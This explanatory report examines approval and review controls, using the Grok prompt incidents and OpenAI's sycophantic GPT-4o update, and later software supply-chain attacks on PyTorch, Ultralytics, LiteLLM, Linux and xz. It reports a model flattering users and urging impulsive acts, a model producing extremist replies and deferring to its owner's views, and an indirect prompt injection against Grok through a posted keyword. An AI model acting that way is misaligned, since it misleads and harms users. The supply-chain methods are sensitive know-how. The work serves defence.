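The scale also has to apply to checkpoints passed from one run to the next. If a researcher produces a promising checkpoint in an unreviewed trial and a colleague uses it to start a release run, the resulting weights depend on settings that nobody checked, even if the colleague's code is fully approved. The launcher can prevent this by giving each run the lowest level of any of its inputs, so that the team must repeat the trial under the stricter rules before it can release the result. It should also add up the cost of all the runs behind a checkpoint, because a researcher in a hurry could otherwise split one $50,000 run into eleven that each stay below $5,000.

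## Changes to Grok's prompts and to GPT-4o

A change to a system prompt takes effect as soon as the operator saves it, without a training run, so even a launcher that checks every training job does not cover it. In 2025, prompt changes went wrong three times at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok replies in public to users of the social network X. xAI attributed two of the incidents to unauthorised changes. OpenAI had a different problem that April, when it launched an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after weighing its testers' doubts.

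### Two unapproved edits to Grok's prompt

In February 2025 users found a new instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore all sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" (Fortune, 2025). He added that xAI had reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out, and that "the system is working as it should" because users could read the prompts. In another post, now deleted but reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Babuschkin wrote that the employee had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".

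One person could change a public chatbot's instructions alone, and nobody else reviewed the change until outsiders read the result after it went live. They caught it because the line was blatant, and a subtler one might have lasted much longer.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt again. Grok began inserting passages about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, into unrelated conversations. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) gives the examples of a question about a picture of a dog and one about a baseball player's performance. The replies continued for several hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said the change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and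 that someone had "circumvented" its code review process for prompts.

By May, xAI had a review process, but it failed. The company did not name the person who "circumvented" it or explain how they did so. An administrator may have used an exemption from the branch rules. Someone may also have edited the text on the live server, where branch rules don't apply, or changed it after a colleague had approved it. Each of these routes needs a different fix. MFA would have made no difference if the person was an employee with a valid login.

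xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review. It would also set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed, as reported in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Only the added checks work before a change reaches users, and xAI gave no details of them. Sixteen members of Congress asked the company in July which checks it had enacted, in their *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). It is unclear whether xAI answered that question.

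Nearly everything known about the two edits comes from xAI, which had an interest in presenting them as the acts of individuals. The Register's *Whodunit?* (2025) speculated that a staff member wanted either to please Musk or to embarrass him, but offered no evidence for either motive. A two-person rule would probably not stop a change ordered by a company's owner, who could also order a second employee to approve it, but it would at least record both employees' names.

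The prompt may not have been the only thing that changed. The Decoder reports that in tests in April, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI maintained that the prompt was the same. The Decoder suggests further training or adjustments to the model's output as possible causes. New search results could have had a similar effect, so the tests do not prove that anyone intervened. But a team that reviews only its prompts would have no record from which to determine the cause.

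### Published prompts and the failure of July 2025

xAI's new openness met its first serious test within two months. Over the weekend of 4 July the company updated Grok's public instructions, according to PolitiFact. One line, which The Decoder found on GitHub, encouraged well-substantiated claims even if they were "politically incorrect". On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, spread antisemitic tropes and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison's first guess was that the published line had caused it, and xAI removed the line that night.

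xAI's own investigation pointed elsewhere. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that, at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to code "upstream" of the bot had brought a set of outdated instructions back into use. The update stayed live for 16 hours, until xAI switched the bot off. To find the cause, engineers ran ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time to see which part matters. They identified three passages. One called for Grok to tell it like it is without fear of offending people, another to match the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. In a thread full of extremist posts, matching the tone meant producing more extremism.

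Willison searched the history of the published prompts for the passage about offending people and found that it had never appeared there, so reading every public commit since May would not have revealed it. He noted that xAI updated the public repository by hand and recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. An automatic copy of the prompt file might still have missed the July text, because other code brought in the old instructions.

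xAI has not disclosed whether a second person approved the upstream update. A reviewer could have approved it in good faith. If the old instructions were already stored somewhere in the codebase, the diff may have shown only the few lines of code that switched them on.

In an August letter to members of the House, obtained by Jewish Insider, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, called the episode "a bug, plain and simple" and stressed that nobody had altered the model's parameters or training data. Ian Bicking, a programmer whom Willison quotes, doubted that a prompt could be the whole explanation, since a small prompt change does not push other companies' models into Nazism. Both may be right, because the model could have stayed the same and still been unusually susceptible to such instructions. A prompt can be harmless with one model and dangerous with another, so a team needs to repeat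 its tests when either the prompt or the model changes.

The public repository proved more useful a week later, after xAI had released Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and gave that as its name. When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up Musk's. xAI published the prompt changes meant to correct both behaviors, so Willison could compare the company's explanation with the text. Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, had wondered in May whether publication would be "transparency theater that ends quickly" (DiResta), but xAI still listed the repository as public in October 2025. The July failure suggests, however, that a public copy can be incomplete without anyone outside the company knowing.

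### Checking the prompt that reaches the model

A system prompt is configuration, and like other configuration it often comes from several places. A server may combine a general prompt, product-specific rules, the date, search results and the user's message before it passes the text to the model. Reviewing the main prompt file covers only one of these parts.

The remedy resembles the resolved configuration that a training launcher records. The server separates the fixed instructions from the content that varies with each conversation, and lists where every fixed part came from:

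```
model: chat-model-07
part 1: base_prompt.md       # approved
part 2: reply_rules.md       # approved
part 3: old_persona.txt      # added by code, not approved
```

It then computes a fingerprint of the combination:

F = SHA-256(model version ‖ fixed instructions in order ‖ tool settings)

The server uses a combination only if two people have approved its fingerprint F, and otherwise falls back on the last approved version. If xAI had run this check in July and counted the outdated instructions among the fixed parts, F would have changed and the bot would have kept its old prompt. The check would also have caught the February and May edits, as long as whoever made them could not also change the list of approved fingerprints. The same program can publish the assembled instructions to keep the public copy complete.

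The fingerprint leaves out the variable content, which can also carry instructions. Willison describes how Fabian Stelzer showed in February 2025 that he could post an instruction and a rare keyword on X, and that Grok would follow the instruction whenever somebody used the keyword. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, requires no access to the company's systems, so no approval rule can prevent it.

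### How OpenAI approved a flattering model

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to please users at the expense of honest or sensible advice. Besides flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. No one bypassed a review to release the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of it.

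OpenAI builds such updates from many small adjustments, which it tests separately and then combines. It trains the model with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The result depends on the relative weights of these signals. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed the use of memory and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

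As when one engineer doubles the brevity weight and another halves the learned reward, two changes that look harmless separately can do harm together. They can even reverse what training favours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward for an honest reply exceeds the reward for a flattering one by 0.6. Change A reduces this margin by 0.4 and change B by 0.3:

| Changes included | Margin for the honest reply | Training favours |
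|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.6 | Honesty |
| A only | 0.2 | Honesty |
| B only | 0.3 | Honesty |
| Both | −0.1 | Flattery |

Unlike the reversed sign in OpenAI's code in 2019, neither change contains an error that a careful reader could point to.

OpenAI described this explanation as an early assessment and published no experiment that isolates the effect of each change. Its simpler first explanation, published on 29 April in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), in a post also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, found the first explanation "relatively thin" but compared the longer one to a good postmortem of a service outage. The longer explanation is more candid than anything xAI published about the May change to Grok's prompts.

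### What OpenAI's tests showed before the launch

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new model and compare their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused on harm by malicious users. The company also had experienced staff talk to the model at length, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy.

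OpenAI's launch process did not test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and the Model Spec, the company's public guidelines for model behaviour, discourages it. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good metrics against a few people's unease. It launched because of the positive signals from users and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI's A/B test results were weaker evidence than they looked because the tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures, and the update had trained the model partly on ratings of the same kind. A model trained on such ratings will probably score well on them, whether or not its advice has improved. MLOps Community's *Prompt Deployment Goes Wrong*, written by practitioners who run machine learning systems, adds that human feedback is noisy and that teams should check it against other kinds of evaluation, such as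 safety tests.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Users therefore had the flattering model for roughly four days, whereas Grok's July incident lasted 16 hours.

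OpenAI does not describe how its engineers review individual edits to the reward code, so its account provides no evidence about two-person review of those edits. Another approver for the launch would probably have made little difference, because that person would have seen the same favourable results and the process did not require anyone to act on the testers' unease.

Afterwards, in May 2025, OpenAI said that behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, could in future block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. That commitment means little until somebody uses it to stop a launch the company wants. OpenAI also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, gave more weight to hands-on testing and planned an optional early phase for volunteers in some cases. It promised to announce even subtle updates, having said little about this one in advance.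 About two weeks later, the security expert Bruce Schneier told The Register in comments about Grok that users cannot trust models whose behaviour changes without explanation, whatever the cause.

### What an approval record should contain

An enforced rule that nobody can change a prompt alone would have addressed the February edit, and the May edit too if the rule had covered the route the person used. It would not have helped with GPT-4o. To prevent a problem like that, the people who approve a change have to see how the model behaves with it, and at least one of them must be able to stop the release.

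An approval record can require both. In the invented brevity example, the engineer's colleague saw a diff with one changed number. A fuller record for the same change might look like this:

| Entry | Example for the brevity weight | Case that shows the need |
|---|---|---|
| Exact content | Old and new weight, all other reward weights, fingerprint of the assembled prompt | Grok, July |
| Intended effect | Answers about 20% shorter and no less accurate | GPT-4o |
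| Tests of the final combination | Results for the current and the new model, with the number of conversations | GPT-4o |
| Measures that played no part in training | Accuracy and flattery, scored by people who did not supply the reward data | GPT-4o |
| Sample replies | 50 chosen at random, most of them on unrelated subjects | Grok, May |
| Doubts | Each tester's concern in their own words, and what the team did about it | GPT-4o |
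| Decision | Two names, including one person who can refuse and is not responsible for the launch date | Grok, February; GPT-4o |
| Release plan | A small share of users at first, limits that trigger a stop, the version to restore | All four |

The unrelated subjects matter because an instruction can affect more than its target. On 15 May Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. According to The Decoder, this may have been a side effect of an instruction to distrust "mainstream narratives", which was reportedly part of the South Africa edit. The prompts that xAI published that week included a line against deferring blindly to "mainstream authority or media", according to Newsday, so the edit may not have been the only source of such scepticism. A reviewer who read only replies about South Africa would have missed the reply about the Holocaust.

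A prompt change can have a complete record before anyone approves it, because the team can test it immediately on the existing model. A reward change needs two approvals, one before the training run and one before the model reaches users. Before the run, reviewers can judge only the code, the weights and the predicted effect, because they cannot examine the resulting behaviour until the model has been trained.

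The number of conversations belongs in the record because small tests miss a lot. If a new prompt produces an off-topic rant in 1% of replies, the chance that 500 independent test replies contain none is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

so the test will almost certainly reveal the fault. With 50 replies the chance of missing it is about 61%. Comparing two rates takes more data. Suppose that the current model flatters in 5% of conversations and the new one in 8%. With n conversations for each model, the standard error of the difference is

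√(0.05 × 0.95 / n + 0.08 × 0.92 / n)

This is about 2.5 percentage points for n = 200, so a real difference of 3 points could easily be mistaken for chance. For n = 2,000 it is about 0.8 points, so the same difference would be clear.

Even a large sample can't reveal a problem that nobody measures, so the record should include the testers' doubts as well as the scores. An experienced tester can nearly always find something that feels wrong, and a team that stopped for every such feeling would never release anything. A reasonable compromise is to delay the release for a day or two while the team turns the doubt into a test. For GPT-4o, the test could have used 200 conversations in which a user proposes a bad plan, with a count of how often each model endorsed it. If the old model had done so in 10% of cases and the new one in 30%, the gap would have been about five standard errors, and the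 team would have had more than a tester's impression to go on. If the test had found nothing, the team would have lost a day or two, compared with the four days that users spent with the flattering model.

The rules for emergency prompt changes should be less strict. OpenAI's prompt change on Sunday night was useful because it was fast, and a full set of tests would have delayed it. One person should be able to restore an earlier approved prompt, since two people have already agreed to that text. New wording should still need review by a colleague on call, because a hurried fix may be incomplete. xAI, for example, soon had to add "even when asked" to one of its instructions of 15 July. An emergency prompt can also be set to expire, perhaps after three days, so that the server returns to the last fully approved version unless the team has completed the tests.

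## Attacks through build automation at PyTorch and Ultralytics

After two people approve a change to a software library, build automation still has to turn the source code into the package that users install. On GitHub, a machine called a runner carries out the steps in the project's workflow and receives the credentials those steps need, such as a token for uploading the package to PyPI.

*SoK* (Okafor, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2024), a survey of software supply chain security, distinguishes actors such as developers and maintainers, artefacts such as code, and operations such as compiling and publishing. It recommends MFA for actors. Build automation counts as an operation, but it holds its own credentials, as an actor does. It works without MFA, and it can publish a file that no one has checked, because reviewers read the source before the package is built. Attackers used this gap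 between review and build against the software company SolarWinds, adding malicious code during the build.

### PyTorch's build machines

On 9 August 2023, two security researchers, John Stawinski and Adnan Khan, reported to Meta's bug bounty programme that they had gained control of machines that built and tested PyTorch. Before that, their only contribution had been a typo fix. Wiz's *PyTorch GitHub misconfiguration* (2024) gives 11 January 2024 as the date their findings became public.

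Anyone can propose a change to PyTorch, and the project runs automated tests on the proposals. Under GitHub's default setting, a maintainer had to approve the tests for a first-time contributor, but not for someone whose work the project had already merged. Once the project had merged the researchers' typo fix, the tests on their later proposals could run without approval (Willison, 2024).

PyTorch ran some of the tests on machines it managed itself. GitHub's own runners start each job on a clean machine, but a self-managed runner with the default configuration keeps files and background programs from one job to the next, a weakness that SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain* also describes. The researchers submitted a proposal that changed the test instructions, and three machines then ran a program that stayed active after the test finished. When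 a more privileged job used one of these machines, the researchers copied the job's temporary token, which had write access to the repository.

They used that token to obtain two longer-lived tokens belonging to PyTorch's bots, with access to more than 93 repositories, and keys for the cloud storage that held PyTorch releases. To prove their access, they added Stawinski's name to the title of a release. They also deleted the logs of their own jobs. They did not publish any altered code.

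MFA could not have stopped the researchers, because they never logged in as a maintainer and every credential they took belonged to a program. Requiring signatures on the main branch would not have stopped them either, because they made their commit on their own branch. They made it under the name of PyTorch's merge bot, and the build system ran it without proof that the bot had made it.

Review protected the main branch, but the tests ran before anyone had reviewed the proposed change. Tests usually run first because reviewers want to see the results. The researchers concluded from earlier pull requests that the stolen tokens could have satisfied the review rule. One bot could have proposed a change, a second could have approved it, and a third would have merged it on request. The researchers did not try this. A project can prevent such a merge by counting only people's approvals and giving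 no bot the exemption that SLSA allows.

Most of these details come from the researchers, but Meta paid them $5,000, plus 10% for its delay, which supports the main finding. The project had already had a warning earlier in 2023, when another researcher, Marcus Young, gained access to one PyTorch build machine. He received $10,000 for his report.

### Two waves of malicious Ultralytics packages

Criminals used a similar route against Ultralytics, a computer vision library with almost 60 million downloads. They published four malicious versions on PyPI between 4 and 7 December 2024. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the packages installed a program that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's computer, and were available for more than 12 hours.

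Users discovered the attack. *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) reports that one user noticed that the code in version 8.3.41 on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub, and that another complained of a processor running at 100%.

The first wave consisted of versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42. One of the project's workflows handled pull requests from outsiders, and the attacker submitted one containing text that the workflow ran as a command. Schneier notes in *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* that this weakness was known and that someone had reported it before. The attacker used it to tamper with the build cache, a store of files that later jobs reuse to save time. The release job then published the altered files from the cache in the package, while the source code in the repository stayed clean.

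In the second wave, the attacker no longer needed the build and uploaded versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 directly, using a copied upload token. The project had moved to trusted publishing, but the old token was still valid and available to the workflow.

PyPI could distinguish the two waves because trusted publishing also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which repository and workflow published a package. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the first two packages had valid attestations from Ultralytics's own workflow, so investigators could rule out a stolen upload token and knew the malicious code had entered through the source or the build. The last two packages had no attestations, and no activity in the repository explained them. Schulz and colleagues attribute all four releases to the workflow, but PyPI's account is more reliable because it is based on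 these records.

PyPI already required MFA from people who published packages, but this did not affect either wave because the release job and the old token both worked without a login. Signed commits would not have helped, since the attacker did not change any commit on the main branch. The packages in the first wave had a genuine signature that correctly showed their origin. Reviewers would not have found the miner by reading the source, even if they had read all of it.

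### LiteLLM in March and October 2026

In 2026, attackers twice exploited the same gap at LiteLLM, a library that lets programs use models from many companies through one interface. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* put the library's downloads at more than 95 million a month.

The March attack began with Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. LiteLLM's build automation downloaded the newest version of Trivy on every run without checking its hash. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, attackers released a malicious version of Trivy, which ran inside LiteLLM's pipeline and stole the credentials there. The attackers then uploaded two malicious LiteLLM packages to PyPI, where they stayed for about 40 minutes on 24 March, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Endor Labs found that the malicious code was not in the GitHub repository.

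An official advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), also attributes the attack to a token exposed through Trivy. The SANS Internet Storm Center relayed a different explanation from the security company ReversingLabs, which concluded that the attackers had taken over the personal GitHub account of LiteLLM's chief executive. Both explanations may be true, because ReversingLabs believed his credentials were among those stolen earlier in the same campaign.

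Trivy's maker, Aqua, had itself failed to shut out an earlier intruder. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that Aqua replaced its credentials over several days in March, so an attacker with a still-valid token could have copied the new ones as they appeared.

LiteLLM then tightened its release process. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists trusted publishing, signed container images, a private repository for releases and a rule that only an account tied to one office laptop could publish. On 21 October, attackers still used this process to publish a malicious version, 1.107.0.

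The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the project's own analysis. On 27 May somebody mistakenly committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The team flagged the key, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the system and found a GitHub token belonging to an owner of the whole organisation. With that token the attacker ran workflows that stole similar tokens from two engineers.

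The owner's token could turn off branch protection. The attacker replaced the release workflow with one that fetched its source from "Berri-AI/litellm", a lookalike of the real "BerriAI/litellm". LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule earlier that week so that two engineers could ship daily fixes, and any two engineers could now trigger and approve a release. The attacker triggered the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the attacker used a third account to delete the workflow records.

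LiteLLM first suspected that the intruder had used a recently patched flaw and found the tokens in log files. Two days after the attack, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traced it to the exposed key.

The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads in the 101 minutes before PyPI blocked the package. The malware ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload.

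The October attack exposed a weakness in release approval as well as in unreviewed builds. LiteLLM required two people to approve a release, but the platform counted two tokens as two people. The approvals were not independent, because one forgotten key had led to all three tokens. MFA did not apply to the tokens. LiteLLM wrote that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious release, so the signature was genuine. The source LiteLLM published on GitHub for version 1.107.0 did not contain the malware.

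The attackers at Ultralytics and LiteLLM wanted computing power and credentials. Neither case involved a reported attempt to change how a model behaves, though the same access would have allowed it. A malicious release of PyTorch could bring an edit like the one alleged at ByteDance to every team that installs it. Attackers can also use stolen credentials to compromise other libraries. In November 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*). Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* reports that both versions were published within 33 minutes and that they searched for the secrets that GitHub workflows use.

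### Approval before outsiders' code runs

PyTorch could have required a maintainer's approval before running tests on any outsider's proposal. A maintainer who looked at the researchers' second proposal would have seen that it rewrote the test instructions. Stawinski recommended requiring this approval, but PyTorch chose other controls.

Approval might also have stopped the first wave at Ultralytics. The attacker put the command in a branch name, and Legit Security's *The Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack* argues that a maintainer would probably have noticed the suspicious name. The rule would not have helped LiteLLM in either attack, because in March the malicious code arrived in a tool the project had chosen to run, and in October the attacker had insiders' tokens.

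The drawback of requiring approval is that maintainers who get many requests may start to approve them without looking, and PyTorch typically ran more than ten workflows an hour. Willison suggested that GitHub make it more obvious when an approval gives a contributor lasting permissions. A project can also reduce the burden by letting simple checks run without approval on GitHub's machines, with no credentials, and requiring approval only for jobs that need the project's own hardware.

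### Disposable machines and separate credentials

The system deletes a disposable build machine after one job. At PyTorch, this would have stopped the researchers' program when their test ended, before a more privileged job arrived. Builds would be somewhat slower because each job would have to install its tools again, and projects with unusual hardware may find disposable machines hard to arrange.

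At Ultralytics, the malicious files passed from one job to another through the cache, so disposable machines alone would not have stopped the attack. PyPI advises projects not to use shared caches when they build a release. Without a shared cache, the release job takes longer, but it does not pick up files that a test job left behind.

Projects should also keep publishing credentials away from jobs that run tests. Okafor and colleagues call the general principle separation, meaning that parts of the system should connect only where necessary. At PyTorch, the first token the researchers copied had write access to the repository. A read-only token would have let them download code that was already public. At LiteLLM in March, the malicious scanner could steal an upload token because it ran in a pipeline that held one. It would have found much less to steal in a separate job without publishing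 credentials.

A training launcher needs the same division. The brevity team runs a short training trial on every pull request before anyone reviews it. That trial should be able to read a small sample of the data but have no access to the storage where the team keeps checkpoints for release. Otherwise an engineer, or an outsider with her token, could change the released model by opening a pull request, even if nobody approved it.

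LiteLLM could also have pinned Trivy to the hash of a version it had checked. In March, customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were unaffected because that image pinned its dependencies. Packagist's *Securing our GitHub Actions workflows with zizmor* points out that pinning turns silent updates into changes that somebody can review. It adds that a pinned hash is only as trustworthy as that review, and that the project stops receiving fixes until someone updates the hash.

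### Short-lived credentials and a human approver

Ultralytics already used short-lived publishing credentials but had kept its old token, and revoking that token would have prevented the second wave. LiteLLM's March attackers also relied on a stored upload token, according to the official advisory, and trusted publishing would have removed it. After the Ultralytics attack, PyPI said it could detect tokens a project had stopped using so that the project could revoke them.

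Short-lived credentials do not help if the attacker controls the job that receives them. Both the first wave at Ultralytics and LiteLLM's October release went through each project's normal publishing process, so PyPI had no reason to refuse them.

For that case, a project can make the release job wait until a person approves it. At Ultralytics, a person who checked only the version number and the source would probably have approved the malicious package, because both looked normal. To catch the change, the approver would have had to open the finished package and compare it with the source, as a user later did. A program can do most of this comparison by listing every file in the package that does not match the approved commit.

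LiteLLM had an approver in October, but the platform accepted a stolen token as approval. A stronger rule would require someone to touch a hardware key for each release, which an attacker with only a token could not do. The laptop rule that LiteLLM relaxed had a similar effect. However, an attacker with an owner's token might have been able to switch off the approval rule on GitHub, just as this attacker switched off branch protection.

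Final approval is therefore safer in the package registry, as in npm's staged publishing, because an attacker who takes over the project's GitHub organisation does not automatically control the maintainers' registry accounts. Small projects may find this inconvenient for daily releases, and LiteLLM widened its release rights for that reason.

### Tying a package to its commit

Build provenance lets users check a package themselves. When the build system creates a package, it signs a statement containing the package's hash h, the source repository r, the workflow w and the commit c. A user's installer knows the expected repository R and workflow W, and it can obtain the set M of approved commits on the main branch. It then applies this rule:

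accept ⇔ signature valid, hash(package) = h, r = R, w = W and c is in M

PyPI published attestations in December 2024, but installers did not yet check packages against an expected origin in this way. The rule would have given mixed results:

| Malicious release | What the provenance showed | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | The project's real repository and workflow | Probably accepted |
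| Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | No statement | Rejected |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | Direct upload with stolen credentials | Rejected if installers required a statement |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0, container image | The lookalike repository as the source | Rejected if the check compared exact names |

LiteLLM's October image is the clearest case of an attack that could have been caught. Its build record named "Berri-AI/litellm", so comparing that with the correct name would have exposed the attack before anyone ran the image. A program would catch the extra hyphen, which a person could easily overlook. Checking the signature alone would not have revealed the attack, because the real pipeline had produced it.

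A missing statement is a warning only if the project's normal releases have one. Users of a project that sometimes uploads packages by hand cannot tell a malicious upload from a routine one. A project that adopts trusted publishing should therefore also disable all other ways of publishing and announce that it will never use them.

The first wave of the Ultralytics attack would probably pass a provenance check, because provenance records where a build took place and this one took place where it should have. To detect tampering inside the build, somebody has to repeat it, as Guix users can. Okafor and colleagues describe using several independent builders for this. If one builder's cache contains a malicious file, its package will have a different hash from the others. This works only if the builders do not share the cache and the build avoids details that vary each time, such as the current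 date. These conditions are fairly easy to meet for a package of plain Python files and harder for a library like PyTorch, which includes large amounts of compiled code for different processors.

Users can also wait before they install a new version. Strangers found all four Ultralytics packages within days, and the LiteLLM packages stayed up for less than two hours. If the brevity team had pinned its libraries by hash and waited a week before adopting new versions, it would have avoided every malicious release in the table. It would still need a way to approve urgent security fixes sooner. Waiting works only because other users install new versions immediately and report problems. A week's wait would not protect the team from a subtler change, such as altered data shuffling, which might go unnoticed for months.

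## What reviewers catch, from Linux and xz to AI-written code

Two-person review protects a model only if the second person notices that a change is bad. Much of the result in the hypothetical calculation of account takeovers depended on a guess that reviewers approve one in ten disguised changes. Studies of real reviewers suggest that the real share is higher.

### Flawed patches for the Linux kernel

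The Linux kernel has more than 28 million lines of code. Anyone can email a patch to its maintainers, who check it and decide whether to apply it. In *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, Wu and Lu of the University of Minnesota examined whether an outsider could plant a vulnerability this way. They called their method "hypocrite commits", which fix a real but minor problem and create a much worse one.

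The method works because a vulnerability usually depends on several conditions. A use-after-free flaw, for example, requires a program to give back a piece of memory and then use it again. If the kernel already meets some of the conditions, a patch of a few lines can supply the rest. Wu and Lu found more than 6,000 places where a patch might complete a use-after-free flaw. Bug-finding tools may not report these places because nothing is wrong there yet. The Linux project also does not accept patches that only guard against future bugs.

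One real patch, written without harmful intent, added a single line to release a device when the kernel failed to register it. Releasing resources after an error is normally good practice, so the line looked sensible in the diff. But the release also freed a larger structure that another function went on to use, and the code that made the line dangerous was outside the diff. The flaw stayed in the kernel for five years.

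Wu and Lu collected 138 vulnerabilities that small patches had introduced by accident. They estimated that maintainers catch only about 19% of use-after-free flaws when a patch involves concurrency (parts of a program running at the same time). That was the lowest rate for any factor they measured, so it does not describe Linux review in general. According to the researchers' *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)*, their own test used only three half-formed vulnerabilities. That is enough to show that an attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed.

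The test caused a bitter dispute. The researchers had sent the patches under false identities in August 2020, according to HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum*. They argued that the experiment was safe because the flawed patches stayed in email and never entered any Linux branch. In April 2021, after more suspicious patches arrived from the university, the maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman banned its submissions. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board then reviewed all known earlier kernel commits from the university, according to *The TAB report on the UMN affair*. In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the University of Minnesota's computer science department apologised for an "inappropriately designed" project and the extra work it had caused.

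The researchers deceived volunteers and used up their time, though they were probably right that no Linux user was in danger. The damage to trust took up far more time than the test itself, because maintainers could no longer assume that the nearly 400 bug-fix patches the university had sent since 2018 were sent in good faith. The board's search missed an email address that a visiting student had used for four patches, which shows that names and addresses are an unreliable way to trace one group's work.

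Wu and Lu suggested that contributors should promise not to introduce bugs on purpose. An attacker would simply make the promise.

### The xz maintainer

Wu and Lu assumed an attacker who could not merge code, but the attacker behind the xz backdoor spent more than a year earning permission to do so. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name "Jia Tan" sent a first, harmless patch to the compression library on 29 October 2021. Lasse Collin maintained xz as an unpaid hobby and had little time for it. From April 2022, accounts named "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens" complained about his slowness and urged him to hand over the project. According to the timeline, both people were probably invented.

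By the end of 2022 Jia Tan was merging commits directly, a power that came with the role of co-maintainer (The Intercept, 2024). On 23 February 2024 Tan added a backdoor inside two compressed test files, and the next day published a release that activated it. On some Linux systems, the backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on a server without logging in.

If a rule had required Collin's approval, he would have seen the test files, but he could not have read them. The project had long documented that many such files were made by hand and had no source code. The script that extracted the backdoor was even harder to review because it was never in a commit. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that it existed only in the release packages.

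Collin did handle two other changes that helped the attacker. In June 2023 he reworked a patch from "Hans Jansen" that chose the fastest checksum function when a program started. The backdoor later used this mechanism to take control, but the patch could have been an innocent improvement, so a reviewer had no reason to object. In February 2024 a small typo disabled the build's check for Landlock, a Linux security feature. The commit lists Collin as committer, and according to the timeline he probably missed the typo.

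Requiring two approvals would have meant choosing a second maintainer, and an attacker patient enough to invent several complaining users could also have invented a helpful contributor to fill that role. A project that knows people only by email cannot easily tell whether two names belong to two people. A company that meets and employs its engineers can tell more easily, unless it accepts approvals from outside contributors.

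Signatures did not help either. Liguori (2024) warned in a reply to Freund's message that the attacker clearly had the signing key and could have altered older releases too.

Andres Freund, a software developer, found the xz backdoor because a rejected login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 and a memory-checking tool reported errors. He told the Linux distributions on 28 March, 33 days after the first malicious release. By then the affected versions were mostly on pre-release systems. He noticed the program's behavior before he looked for the code responsible, and a faster backdoor might have gone undetected for much longer.

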